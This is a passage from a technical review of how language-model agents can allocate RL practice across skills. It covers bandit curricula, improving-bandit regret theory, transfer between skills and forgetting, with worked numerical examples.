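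Wang and colleagues report that the average score on 15 groups of logic problems rose from 0.90 to 1.17. But the 15 individual scores in their table average 1.02, so the gain is 0.12, not 0.27. If every answer was readable, that is about 3 more right answers in 100. Nine groups improved, four got worse and two stayed the same.

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which group to practise. A greedy rule, which always chose the group with the highest upper confidence bound, tended to settle on one group early. After 100 steps on puzzles of varying length, it scored −0.91 and −1.38 on the two longest kinds, while a softmax rule that spread practice across groups scored −0.66 and −1.16. They also prove that their rule loses little compared with always practising the best single group, but the proof assumes that payoffs stay fixed, and they change during training.

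#### PAC

Yu and colleagues object that a large absolute advantage shows only that practice is changing the model, and the change may not raise its success rate. They multiply the absolute advantage $a_i$ by a factor for recent progress:

$$u_i = a_i\,(1+s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the slope of the skill's rewards over the last 16 steps, divided by the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. Suppose three skills have an absolute advantage of 0.5 each and slopes of 0.06, 0.02 and −0.02. Their payoffs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The slope keeps its sign, so a skill that the agent is forgetting loses priority unless its absolute advantage rises, the opposite of what an allocator based on absolute learning progress would do.

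This is the best of the three comparisons because it runs each method three times and includes both earlier bandits. The table gives average accuracy on the harder puzzles and on a mix of mathematics, code and logic.

| Test and model size | Random | Self-Evolving Curriculum | DUMP | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder puzzles, 3 billion | 25.5% | 26.7% | 25.5% | 30.2% |
| Harder puzzles, 7 billion | 33.1% | 34.0% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
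| Mixed subjects, 7 billion | 43.5% | 47.2% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| Mixed subjects, 32 billion | 55.6% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% |

The older bandits barely beat random sampling on the puzzles. PAC leads in every row, though its 1.1-point lead over DUMP with the largest model is no bigger than the usual variation between runs. Its 8.2-point lead over random sampling on mixed subjects with the 7-billion-parameter model comes almost entirely from logic, where its accuracy was 88.8% against 64.0%. PAC matched random sampling on code, at about 22%, and did slightly worse on mathematics, averaging 44.6% against 45.0%.

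The ablations used the same model and mix. Accuracy fell from 51.7% to 50.2% without the absolute advantage, to 49.6% with a softmax instead of Thompson sampling, and to 47.2% without the progress factor. Yu and colleagues conclude that progress matters most. But the results without the progress factor match those of Self-Evolving Curriculum to three decimal places on all five benchmarks, even though the two methods should use different selection rules. If they are the same runs, the 4.5-point drop combines the effects of changing both the payoff and the selection rule.

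The allocation record also fits Yu and colleagues' explanation poorly. PAC gave logic about 60% of the practice between steps 51 and 200, then cut it to about 25%. They credit the progress factor for the cut and say that an allocator based on advantage alone would have kept overpractising logic. But by step 250 the absolute advantage for logic had fallen to 0.21, below mathematics at 0.35 and code at 0.32, so such an allocator would also have favoured the other subjects. The progress factor may still have helped, since PAC beat both bandits that lacked it, but these numbers do not show how.

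### What the payoff should measure

The argument for absolute advantage assumes that a large advantage means a large update to the model's weights, and that a large update means a lot of learning. Both assumptions are doubtful when the arms are different subjects. The average absolute advantage helps set an upper limit on the size of the update. Wang and colleagues state this as a lower limit, which does not hold in general because the effects of different answers can cancel out.

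In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger advantages lead to larger updates, and larger updates to larger gains, on mixes of code, mathematics, number puzzles and financial questions. Larger absolute advantages went with larger updates within a subject but not between subjects. Financial questions produced much larger updates than mathematics at the same advantage. Large updates did not mean large gains either. The squared size of the updates from code was up to 15 times that from mathematics, but code was among the subjects that improved least.

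Subjects with larger updates then got more practice. Average accuracy was 0.4 to 3.7 points lower than with equal shares in five of six comparisons, and 0.9 points higher in the sixth. Absolute advantage is therefore a more reasonable payoff for choosing among difficulty levels of one subject, as in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, than for choosing between mathematics and code.

A good training signal also doesn't guarantee good test results. McKenzie and colleagues compared five ways of choosing mathematics problems, and their bandits produced useful groups of attempts about 40% more often than uniform sampling. The models learned their training problems faster, but no method was best on every test. One remedy is to use improvement on the tests that matter as the bandit's reward. *Actor-Curator* (2026) does this by estimating how much each problem raises performance on a fixed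 evaluation set.

### Unequal costs

None of the three main comparisons gives every method exactly the same amount of computing. Chen and colleagues give every multi-skill method the same number of training steps, problems per step and attempts per problem, as do Yu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues compare results at equal steps. But harder problems often need longer answers, and *DUET* (2026) notes that generating attempts accounts for much of the computing used in this kind of training. An allocator that moves practice towards hard problems can therefore use more computing for the same number of attempts. Trying out temperatures and update rates also takes computing that random sampling does not need.

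*CERO* (2026), which presents a method for dividing attempts among problems, makes a stricter comparison of four methods, giving each the same processors and 256,000 attempts. The computing they used differed by only about 3% of the average, though each figure comes from a single run.

When skills differ in cost, the allocator should rank them by gain per unit of cost. If a batch of skill $i$ costs $c_i$ and brings a weighted gain of $w_i g_i$, the quantity to compare is

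$$\frac{w_i\, g_i}{c_i}.$$

In 2017, Graves and colleagues divided each payoff by an estimate of the processing time. *DUET* goes further by setting both the number of attempts and the maximum answer length under one shared limit on output.

The agent should also count the time it spends on testing. Suppose a batch of coding practice adds 0.3 points and takes 10 minutes, while a batch of web research adds 0.6 points and takes 30 minutes. The two skills have equal weight, and testing either one takes 20 minutes.

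| | Coding | Web research |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per batch | 0.30 points | 0.60 points |
| Gain per hour, practice only | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Gain per hour, test after every batch | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Gain per hour, test after every fourth batch | 1.20 | 1.03 |

Training on web research looks better when gains are measured per batch, but coding looks better per hour. Frequent testing puts web research ahead per hour too, because each test takes a fixed 20 minutes, which adds proportionally more time to coding's shorter batches. Testing less often restores coding's lead, but the agent then acts on older information. The agent therefore has to choose a skill and a testing frequency together.

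This is largely why payoffs that come from practice itself are appealing. In their addition experiments, Matiisen and colleagues had to test separately on all tasks after each training step, while the three newer systems need no separate testing. Signals from practice can still slow training, however. McKenzie and colleagues also tested a method that discards any problem whose attempts all succeed or all fail and draws replacements until the batch is full. Every problem it kept was useful, but training took much longer than with their bandit because generating the discarded attempts also took time.

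### What people still decide

People wrote the list of arms for all three systems, usually by sorting existing datasets by subject and difficulty. An allocator can only change each arm's share of training, so it cannot separate trivial problems from impossible ones within the same arm. McKenzie and colleagues remove part of this dependence on people by grouping problems according to how the model represents them internally, which requires no human labels. But the groups still come from a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems that people assembled, so regrouping them could not lead the agent to web research.

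People also choose the payoff signal, which stands in for the objective in these systems. None of the three main payoffs weights skills by how much people need them. A point of absolute advantage counts the same in logic puzzles as in code, even if users never ask the agent to solve logic puzzles. Multiplying the payoffs by weights would be easy, but someone has to supply them.

People also set the total budget. Under all three selection rules, the shares add up to 100% of every batch, whatever the payoffs are. If the agent has stopped improving at everything it practises, a softmax over equally low averages divides the practice evenly, and training continues until it reaches the number of steps people chose at the start.

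## What bandit theory guarantees when skills grow with practice

The usual guarantees for bandit algorithms assume that pulling an arm leaves it unchanged. Practice is meant to change a skill, so the proof for *DUMP* does not cover real training. *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) defines a bandit that allows for this change. It has $k$ arms, and the $n$th pull of arm $i$ gives a reward of $f_i(n)$, where $f_i$ never decreases and is unknown to the agent in advance. An arm changes only when the agent pulls it. The agent has $T$ pulls, called the *horizon*, and tries to maximize its total reward.

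Heidari and colleagues had crowdsourcing in mind, where each arm is a worker who gets better at an unfamiliar job such as tracing neurons in brain images. For a self-directed agent, a pull is a task that also serves as practice, and the payoff is how well the agent does it. The allocators in the previous section instead used an estimate of how much the agent learned as the payoff.

Most results also assume diminishing returns, and many authors call an improving bandit with this property a *rising bandit*.

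### A late bloomer

Suppose skill A always pays 0.5. Skill B pays $n/100$ on its $n$th pull until it reaches 1, where it stays.

| Pulls available | Total from A alone | Total from B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 12.75 |
| 99 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 150.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 950.5 |

B's reward reaches A's at the 50th pull, but B needs 99 pulls for its total reward to catch up. The right choice therefore depends on the horizon. An agent with 50 pulls should stay with A, and an agent with 1,000 should work on B from the start.

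An agent that follows current payoff tries B once, gets 0.01 and never goes back. *External regret*, the most common measure of an algorithm's losses, would show hardly any loss here. It compares the agent's total with what a fixed choice would have earned from the payoffs available at the time. Because the agent pulled B only once, B's available payoff stayed at 0.02, or about 20 over 1,000 pulls, so A looks like the right choice. Heidari and colleagues instead use *policy regret*, which compares the agent with the best plan, including the payoff growth that plan's practice would produce. By this measure the agent loses about 451.

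An agent that follows learning progress chooses B from the start, since A never improves. That is the right choice for 1,000 pulls but the wrong one for 50. After 100 pulls, B stops improving and both skills show zero progress, although B now yields twice as much reward per pull. If the agent then splits its time evenly, its total reward over 1,000 pulls is 725.5. If B had levelled off at 0.4, the agent would have spent 40 pulls on a skill that was never worth choosing. For this objective, the agent needs to know each skill's reward level and the horizon, as well as how fast each skill is improving.

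The algorithm that Heidari and colleagues propose uses all of these. It pulls every remaining arm in turn and keeps two estimates of the total reward each would give over the whole horizon. The pessimistic estimate assumes that improvement stops now, while the optimistic one assumes that it continues at the latest rate until the reward per pull reaches its maximum of 1. With diminishing returns, the true total must lie between them. The algorithm drops an arm once its optimistic estimate is no higher than another arm's pessimistic one.

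With 1,000 pulls, the algorithm drops A after 52 pulls of each skill, because by then B is sure to earn at least 506 and A can earn only 500. It finishes with 924.5. If B had levelled off at 0.4, the algorithm would have dropped it after 41 pulls and finished with 488.1. Compared with always pulling A, testing B gains about 424 in the first case and loses about 12 in the second. With only 90 pulls, the algorithm drops B after the second one, because B would earn just 40.95 even if it grew without interruption, while A would earn 45.

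### Why the best plan pulls one arm

In an improving bandit, pulling one particular arm for the entire horizon is always optimal. Heidari and colleagues proved this, and *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (Li, 2026) gives a short argument. Since an arm's payoffs never fall as it is pulled, its average payoff per pull never falls. If arm $i$ gets $n_i$ of the $T$ pulls, it earns at most a share $n_i/T$ of what it would have earned with all $T$, and so at most that share of the best arm's total. These shares add up to 1, so no mixed plan can beat the best arm. In the example, 500 pulls of each skill would earn 700.5, compared with 950.5 for giving all 1,000 pulls to the better skill.

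The argument holds without diminishing returns, but an agent that has to find the best arm needs them. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) describes an arm that gives a reward of 0 for the first half of the horizon and 1 afterwards, among others that always give 0. An agent can't tell which arm is which until it is too late to switch. Web research in the invented week also violates the assumption of diminishing returns, so none of the algorithms' guarantees below cover it.

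The loss can be large even when returns diminish. Blum and Ravichandran give an example with two arms whose rewards rise at the same rate until halfway through the horizon, when one levels off at 0.5 and the other continues to 1. Over 1,000 pulls, the first earns about 375 and the second about 500. An agent that has pulled only the first arm and discovers halfway that it is the worse one should still stay with it, because switching would reduce its total to about 250. If the agent chose its arm at random, it loses about 62 on average, and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon when the curves are stretched to match. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, prove that every algorithm loses at least about $T/64$ over $T$ pulls on some pair of curves like these.

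### Worst-case guarantees for many skills

Because the loss can grow in proportion to the horizon, theorists often measure an algorithm by its *competitive ratio*, which is the best arm's total divided by the algorithm's expected total on the worst possible set of curves. A ratio of 10 means that the agent's expected total is at least a tenth of the best arm's. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes the horizon is long enough to try the skills properly.

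| Method | Ratio for $k$ skills | For 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rotation | $k^2$ | 10,000 |
| Best method without random choices | $k$ | 100 |
| Best method with random choices | $\sqrt{k}$ | 10 |

The first two rows come from *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022). Equal rotation does badly when one skill improves steadily and the rest yield no reward. With 100 skills, the good one gets a hundredth of the pulls and improves only a hundredth as much, so the agent earns about 1/10,000 of the reward it would get by practicing only that skill.

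Patil and colleagues' own algorithm does not need to know the horizon. After pulling each arm twice, it repeatedly estimates what every arm would have earned from as many pulls as the most-practised arm has had, if its latest rate of improvement had continued. It then pulls the arm with the highest estimate. In the late-bloomer example, it pulls A almost exclusively until A has had 99 pulls, then moves to B, and earns 901 from 1,000 pulls. It also returns to any arm that is still improving, so with enough time every arm gets arbitrarily close to its full potential. This mattered to Patil and colleagues because their arms stand for people or communities that have had unequal opportunities.

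They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a ratio below $k/2$. With 100 skills and 10,000 pulls, some skill gets no more than 100 pulls whatever the algorithm does. Suppose that skill's reward would climb steadily to 1 over the 10,000 pulls, while the others climb at the same rate but stop at 0.01. The good skill gives the same rewards as the others for its first 100 pulls, so the agent never earns more than 0.01 from a pull. Its total reward is at most 100, whereas practicing only the good skill would have earned 5,000.

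Patil and colleagues prove this for deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices. They say it extends to randomised algorithms, because these are mixtures of deterministic ones. Later researchers take the result to apply only to deterministic algorithms, and this seems right. Li points out that the proof fixes one deterministic algorithm and then picks curves that are bad for it. The algorithms in a mixture can neglect different skills, so a single set of curves need not be bad for all of them.

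Randomness helps, but Blum and Ravichandran prove that even a randomized algorithm cannot have a ratio below $\sqrt{k}/3$. They give one that achieves a ratio of order $\sqrt{k}$ if it knows the best arm's final payoff, and is worse by a further factor of order $\log k$ if it doesn't. Li removes the logarithmic factor with a simpler method. With 100 skills, the agent would pick 10 at random, spend half its budget testing them equally, and give the other half to the one that pays most. The best skill has a 10% chance of being among the 10. If it is there but isn't chosen, the chosen skill must already pay at least as much as the best skill does after the same amount of practice.

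These guarantees are of little use to an agent with few skills to choose from. With $k$ skills, an agent that picks one at random and sticks with it earns at least $1/k$ of the best total on average. Li's guarantee, including its constant, is about $1/(6.9\sqrt{k})$ of the best total, which is higher than $1/k$ only when there are more than 48 skills. With three skills, Li's method is the same as picking one at random.

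### When to abandon a skill

Blum and Ravichandran's algorithm tries the arms one at a time and needs a rule for when to give up on one. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to curves that rise quickly at first. Let $m$ be an estimate of the best arm's final payoff.

1. Choose an untried arm at random.
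2. After $t$ pulls of it, compare its payoff with the threshold $m\,(t/T)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. (The algorithm actually uses a slightly shorter horizon, $T-k$, to leave time for trying each arm.)
3. Keep pulling the arm as long as its payoff is at or above the threshold.
4. The first time its payoff falls below, abandon it for good and go back to step 1.

With $\alpha = 1$, as in the original version, the threshold is a straight line from zero to $m$. A curve with diminishing returns lies on or above the line from zero to its own endpoint, so the agent never abandons the best arm. The agent can waste time on a bad arm, but only while that arm yields at least the threshold.

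In the late-bloomer example, an agent that starts with B never leaves it and earns 950.5. If it starts with A, it stays for about 500 pulls, until the threshold passes 0.5, and earns about 700 in total. The average, about 825, is below the 924.5 earned by Heidari and colleagues' elimination method. Abandoning skills one at a time does better when there are many skills. If 100 skills look the same for 100 pulls each, elimination rotates equally among them and can use up 10,000 pulls without reaching a decision.

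Blum and colleagues measure how early a curve rises by the smallest $\beta$ for which

$$f(t) \ge f(T)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta} \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

A straight line has $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, an arm must reach at least half its final payoff in the first quarter of the horizon. If every arm meets the condition for a given $\beta$, the best possible ratio falls from order $\sqrt{k}$ to order $k^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. For 100 skills and $\beta = 0.5$, that is 4.6 instead of 10, again leaving out constants. To achieve this ratio, the agent sets $\alpha$ just above $\beta$, which raises the threshold early on so that bad arms are dropped sooner.

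B's curve has $\beta = 2/3$ over 1,000 pulls. With $\alpha = 0.7$, just above $\beta$, the agent gives up on A after about 370 pulls instead of 500, and its average rises to about 857. But setting $\alpha$ too low is dangerous. With $\alpha = 0.5$, below $\beta$, the agent abandons B after a single pull.

Blum and colleagues tested the choice of $\alpha$ on real learning curves from 27 datasets, with 22 machine-learning methods as the arms. The best $\alpha$ varied, but on most datasets the differences between values were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. They suggest learning a good value from earlier problems of the same kind. Li's algorithm achieves a ratio of the best order without knowing $m$, $\beta$ or $T$, provided the agent sees payoffs exactly. If each payoff can be off by a fixed percentage, not knowing both $m$ and $\beta$ worsens the ratio by a factor that grows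 slowly with the number of arms.

### Guarantees that depend on the curves

Worst-case ratios are pessimistic because they include curves that an adversary designed to look alike. Other results bound the policy regret in terms of the curves the agent faces. Heidari and colleagues show that their elimination method loses at most $k\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of pulls per arm needed to tell the best arm from the rest. In the late-bloomer example, $\tau$ is 52, so the bound is 104, but the actual loss is 26. If the curves stay fixed while the horizon grows, the loss becomes a negligible share of the total. This is consistent with the loss of $T/64$, because in that proof the adversary chooses the curves after seeing the horizon.

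Heidari and colleagues assume that payoffs are observed exactly, but a measured success rate is noisy. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) handles noise by averaging over a window of recent pulls before extrapolating. How well this works depends on how fast the gains shrink.

| Gain from the $n$th pull shrinks like | Bound on regret, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|
| $n^{-3/2}$ or faster | $T^{2/3}$ |
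| $n^{-1.2}$ | $T^{0.83}$ |
| $n^{-1}$ or slower | $T$, so no useful guarantee |

Exponential learning curves belong in the first row, but a power law may belong in the second, as it does when the agent's failure rate falls in proportion to $n^{-0.2}$ and its gains therefore shrink like $n^{-1.2}$. The bound in the first row cannot be improved much, since Fiandri and colleagues prove that with noise the regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ even in the easiest case. Ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 10% of the budget for 1,000 pulls and 1% for a million. An agent limited to a few dozen training runs should not expect much from a bound of this kind.

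In simulations by Metelli and colleagues, their extrapolating algorithm helped most when the better of two arms looked better only after many pulls. It did best over the long run in that test, while a version of Thompson sampling that uses only recent data began to adjust after about 100,000 rounds. On 15 arms with randomly generated curves, that version of Thompson sampling came first and the extrapolating algorithm second.

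### Payoff during practice and final competence

The single-arm result depends on an objective that sums the reward from every pull. Only the arm the agent pulls yields a reward, so a skill it has learned but isn't using adds nothing to the total. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent with many skills should specialise.

Suppose two skills both follow the curve $1 - e^{-0.1n}$, and the agent has 20 pulls.

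| Plan | Total payoff during practice | Average competence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pulls of one skill | 11.8 | 43% |
| 10 pulls of each | 8.0 | 63% |

The first plan yields more reward along the way because the agent spends more time on a skill it is already good at. The second leaves the agent better prepared for users who may ask for either skill. The section on known learning curves covered this second goal, for which the best way to spread practice depends on how the skills combine.

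The two objectives can conflict even when only one skill will matter in the end. With 80 pulls in the late-bloomer example, A yields a total reward of 40 and B yields 32.4, but B's reward per pull ends at 0.8 and A's at 0.5. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the agent must identify the arm that would give the highest reward at the end of the budget, regardless of how much reward it loses during the search. The paper shows that when rewards are noisy, no method can do this reliably unless the budget is large enough.

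Both versions of the improving bandit suit a choice among substitutes. If an agent has three designs for a search tool and will keep only one, it has no reason to develop all three. Most of the papers' examples are of this kind, such as choosing which machine-learning method to train for a task.

The other half of Heidari and colleagues' paper, which covers arms whose payoffs fall with each pull, is more useful for an agent that wants high average competence across many skills. If the payoff is the gain in competence, as in the previous section, diminishing returns make it fall, and the gains add up to the agent's final competence. They prove that a simple greedy method then has a policy regret no larger than the number of arms, provided no payoff exceeds 1. For an agent with three skills and gains of at most 2 points per unit of practice, this means the three scores would add up to within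 6 points of the best possible sum, however large the budget.

This guarantee is far stronger than any available for improving payoffs, and it supports following learning progress. But it requires exact measurements of each gain, which would take thousands of test tasks, and it fails for skills that start slowly. It also assumes that practising one skill leaves the others unchanged.

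## Transfer and forgetting between skills

A language-model agent keeps all its trained skills in the same weights, so a training step meant to improve one skill can raise or lower the others. The gain on the practised skill is therefore only part of the step's effect. If a day of mathematics training makes the agent worse at web research, it will later have to use some of its budget to recover that skill.

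### The transfer matrix

Let $M_{ij}$ be the change in skill $j$ from one unit of practice on skill $i$. These numbers form a *transfer matrix*, with the direct gains on its diagonal and transfer everywhere else. If skill $j$ has weight $w_j$, a unit of practice on skill $i$ is worth

$$\sum_j w_j M_{ij}.$$

The table gives invented values for an agent partway through its week, in percentage points per day of practice.

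| Skill practised | Coding | Mathematics | Web research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +3 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 0 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Web research | +2 | +1 | +2 | +5 |

An agent that considers only the skill it practises would choose mathematics, which has the largest direct gain, at 4 points. If all skills count equally, mathematics is the worst choice because its total gain across skills is the smallest. Web research has the largest total gain despite having the smallest direct gain, perhaps because an agent that reads web pages better also reads programming documentation better.

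The weights still matter. If 80% of requests concern coding, 10% web research and 10% mathematics, a day of coding adds 2.5 points, a day of web research 1.9 and a day of mathematics 0.3. Without transfer, a day of web research would add only 0.2.

An allocator that tests every skill regularly also needs to track what caused each change. Suppose an agent spends a day practicing only web research, and its web research and coding scores both rise by 2 points. If the allocator attributes each gain to practice in that skill, it will credit the coding gain to coding practice, even though the agent did none that day.

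The matrix also goes out of date as skills improve, and it leaves out the delayed benefit of practising a prerequisite.

### Three ways to estimate transfer

The most direct way to measure transfer and forgetting is to practise one skill at a time and test every skill before the first block of practice and after each block. With three skills, this takes 12 tests. At a success rate near 50%, each test needs 5,000 tasks for a 2-point effect to equal two standard errors, so the 12 tests take 60,000 tasks. Ten skills would need 110 tests, and the agent would have to repeat them as the effects of practice changed.

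*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured such a matrix for six subjects by training a model on each separately. Practice on questions about tables raised accuracy at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs by 14.6 points, while the same amount of practice on mathematics raised it by only 5.0.

The second method compares gradients. A gradient $g_i$ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's loss, or error, on skill $i$ fastest, so training steps the opposite way. If the step has size $\eta$, the loss $L_j$ on another skill changes by approximately

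$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and practice on skill $i$ should also reduce errors on skill $j$. If they point in opposing directions, practice on one should harm the other. Training computes these gradients anyway, so this method needs no extra tests. But the prediction holds only for a small step, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee better test results.

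The third method assumes that similar tasks help each other, as *MAGELLAN* does when it predicts success on unfamiliar tasks. This takes little compute, because the agent can compare tasks by running each one through the model once, without generating answers. However, similarity alone can't show that two tasks interfere, or that transfer runs mainly one way. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found an example of mainly one-way transfer. Reinforcement learning on open-ended chat prompts, scored by a learned reward model, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. Training with checked answers did less for open-ended tasks, where the gains levelled off.

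### A curriculum that counts transfer

Yang and colleagues built a bandit that uses the gradient method. Its six arms are mathematics, code generation, logic, program simulation, tables and science. At each step it picks one subject, trains on 64 questions from it, and updates a running average of that subject's gradient direction. Every second step, it measures how well each subject's direction agrees with those of the other five. The payoff for a subject is

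$$S = 0.2\,L + 0.8\,T,$$

where $L$ is the average absolute advantage, measured in standard deviations from its recent mean, and $T$ is the agreement with other subjects, scaled so that the worst subject scores about 0 and the best about 1. For example, if science has $L = 1.5$ and $T = 0.4$, its payoff is 0.62. Tables with $L = 0.5$ and $T = 1$ would score 0.90, even though science has the higher learnability.

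They compared this method with random sampling, a fixed schedule that starts with mathematics, and a bandit that uses learnability alone, modelled on Self-Evolving Curriculum. Each subject had 1,000 training questions, except in a third comparison, where the amounts differed. The table gives accuracy averaged across the six subjects and three runs.

| Model | Random | Mathematics first | Learnability only | With transfer |
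|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 31.8% | 32.0% | 32.1% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 29.2% | 29.7% | 28.5% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3, unequal data | 30.8% | not tested | 31.2% | 32.7% |

The learnability-only bandit did little better than random sampling on Qwen and worse on Llama. By step 60 it had put about half of its practice into science, which remained its main subject. The transfer-aware bandit also practised science most at first, then moved towards tables. About two thirds of its lead over the learnability-only bandit on Qwen came from logic and tables. Transfer alone worked almost as well as the combined payoff, while learnability alone was much worse. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that absolute advantage is a poor guide for choosing between subjects.

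The added computing time is small. Yang and colleagues measured an extra 1.06 seconds on a 115-second step, though they used a compressed gradient a quarter the size of the one in their main experiments. Even if the full-size gradient took four times as long, the extra time would be less than 4% of the step.

Mathematics had gradients that opposed those of almost every other subject, so the bandit selected it least often. Yet Llama scored 5 points higher on a standard mathematics test than it did with random sampling, and Qwen scored about the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that practice in other subjects strengthens general problem-solving in a way that gradient comparisons don't detect. Their payoff also gives equal weight to help for every other subject, so an agent whose users mostly want code would need to change the weights.

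### Sharing results between related problems

In Bayesian Manifold Curriculum, McKenzie and colleagues group problems by similarity within one subject, mathematics. The method keeps splitting the groups until no clear subgroups remain, which gives a tree with individual problems as its leaves.

To choose a problem, the method starts at the top of the tree and uses Thompson sampling to pick a branch, then a smaller branch, until it reaches one problem. The result updates the estimate for that problem, then for its group, then for each larger group up to the top. One useful geometry problem therefore makes the method more likely to try other geometry problems, including untried ones. When the problems in a group give very different results, the estimate for the whole group becomes less certain.

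This shares information about problems, which is different from transfer. Two problems may be equally hard for the model without practice on one improving the other. McKenzie and colleagues did find that problems in the same group tended to be useful at the same time, even when the tree wasn't used to choose them, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

They therefore steered practice towards problems that resembled a chosen test. When the target was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model improved on similar English-language competitions. When the target was a mix of all the tests, it did better on Chinese mathematics. The share of useful practice barely changed, so the difference must have come from which problems the model practised. This is better evidence that practising some problems helps with similar ones, though it comes from only two targets. The approach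 doesn't help when no training problem resembles the target, as happened with a set of graduate-level science questions.

### When pulling one arm changes others

Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, give a formal version of the problem. They draw a graph whose nodes are the arms. Pulling an arm advances that arm and every arm linked to it, but the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulled. If $N_i$ is the number of pulls of arm $i$, and $G_{ij}$ is 1 when arms $i$ and $j$ are linked (or are the same arm) and 0 otherwise, then arm $j$ has advanced

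$$\tilde N_j = \sum_i G_{ij} N_i$$

times, and its payoff depends on this number.

With no links between skills, this is the improving bandit of the previous section, where the best plan pulls a single arm throughout, but a link can make it better to switch. In the late-bloomer example, skill A always yields 0.5, while skill B yields $n/100$ on its $n$th pull until it reaches 1. If each pull of A also advances B by one pull, the agent should use A for the first 50 pulls and then switch to B. Its total reward over 1,000 pulls is then 962.75, against 950.5 from B alone. Without the link, the same plan would yield only 925.5.

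If the skills form separate clusters, with all the skills in each cluster linked to one another, the best plan stays in one cluster and always uses the skill that currently gives the highest reward there. For arbitrary graphs, Genalti and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard even when the agent knows every link and every learning curve. They also show that an existing algorithm can, without any information about the graph, keep its losses to a small share of the total when the learning curves flatten quickly enough.

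The version with *falling* payoffs better fits an agent that counts learning gains as its payoff. In that version, practising one skill uses up some of the easy gains in related ones. Finding the best plan is again simple when the skills form clusters and NP-hard in general. Two skills in this model are either fully linked or not linked at all, and links work equally in both directions, so the model can't represent the 2-point effect of web research on coding when coding does nothing for web research. A single graph also can't contain both links that help and links that harm.

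### How much language models forget

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the harm that training does to skills outside the current training data. Training reduces errors on the current examples but doesn't protect skills that those examples don't use.

How much a model forgets depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given examples, while reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) compared the two on Llama and Qwen models and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. The paper attributes this to training on the model's own output. *RL's Razor* (2025) reached a similar result after training dozens of models with different settings. It also found that the more training changed a model's output probabilities, the more the model forgot.

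Training methods that cause less forgetting can also be slower to teach new skills. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions faster with supervised fine-tuning but lost more of its earlier abilities. An agent that compares training methods by their gain per hour should therefore include the time needed to restore lost abilities.

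Estimates of forgetting vary widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier studies in which scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 2% and about 10% after fine-tuning. *CFA* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on four text-only models changed average scores on other tests by less than one point. But the largest drop on a single test was 7.2%, so an agent that tracks only the average could miss a serious loss.

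Models that also process images seem to forget more. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained such models on a series of tasks chosen to be recent and unfamiliar, and found substantial forgetting under reinforcement learning. It points out that some studies that found less forgetting used a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning probably reduces forgetting, but an agent moving into unfamiliar work shouldn't rely on that.

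### How positive progress hides decay

A model can also forget parts of the skill it is practising. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning on fixed sets of logic, mathematics and programming problems. For each test problem, they recorded the best success rate the model had reached so far. They call the average rise from the starting rate to this best rate the *attained gain*, and the average drop from the best rate to the current one the *unrecovered loss*. The change in the overall score is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss.

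The table shows the result for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, with and without *replay*, which mixes old successes into the new training.

| | Standard training | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Attained gain | 28.2 points | 22.1 points |
| Unrecovered loss | 17.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Net gain | 10.7 points | 17.6 points |

An allocator would record 10.7 points of progress under standard training and have no reason to suspect that the model had lost more than that along the way. Taking absolute values doesn't help, because the gains and losses cancel before the allocator sees them. To detect the losses, it would have to track groups of problems within the skill, which takes more test data.

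In the invented example, five days of training on mathematics could lower the agent's web research score by 5 points. An allocator that counts losses as zero would mistakenly fail to raise the priority of web research in response.

Shen and colleagues also showed that the order of practice can cause forgetting by itself. They saved successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained two fresh copies of the model to imitate them, one in the original order and one in random order. The copy trained in the original order had the larger unrecovered loss in all six comparisons and the lower final accuracy in four. For a Llama model on programming, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. An agent therefore has a reason to interleave skills even when the total time on each is fixed, which was not the case in the earlier analysis of independent skills.

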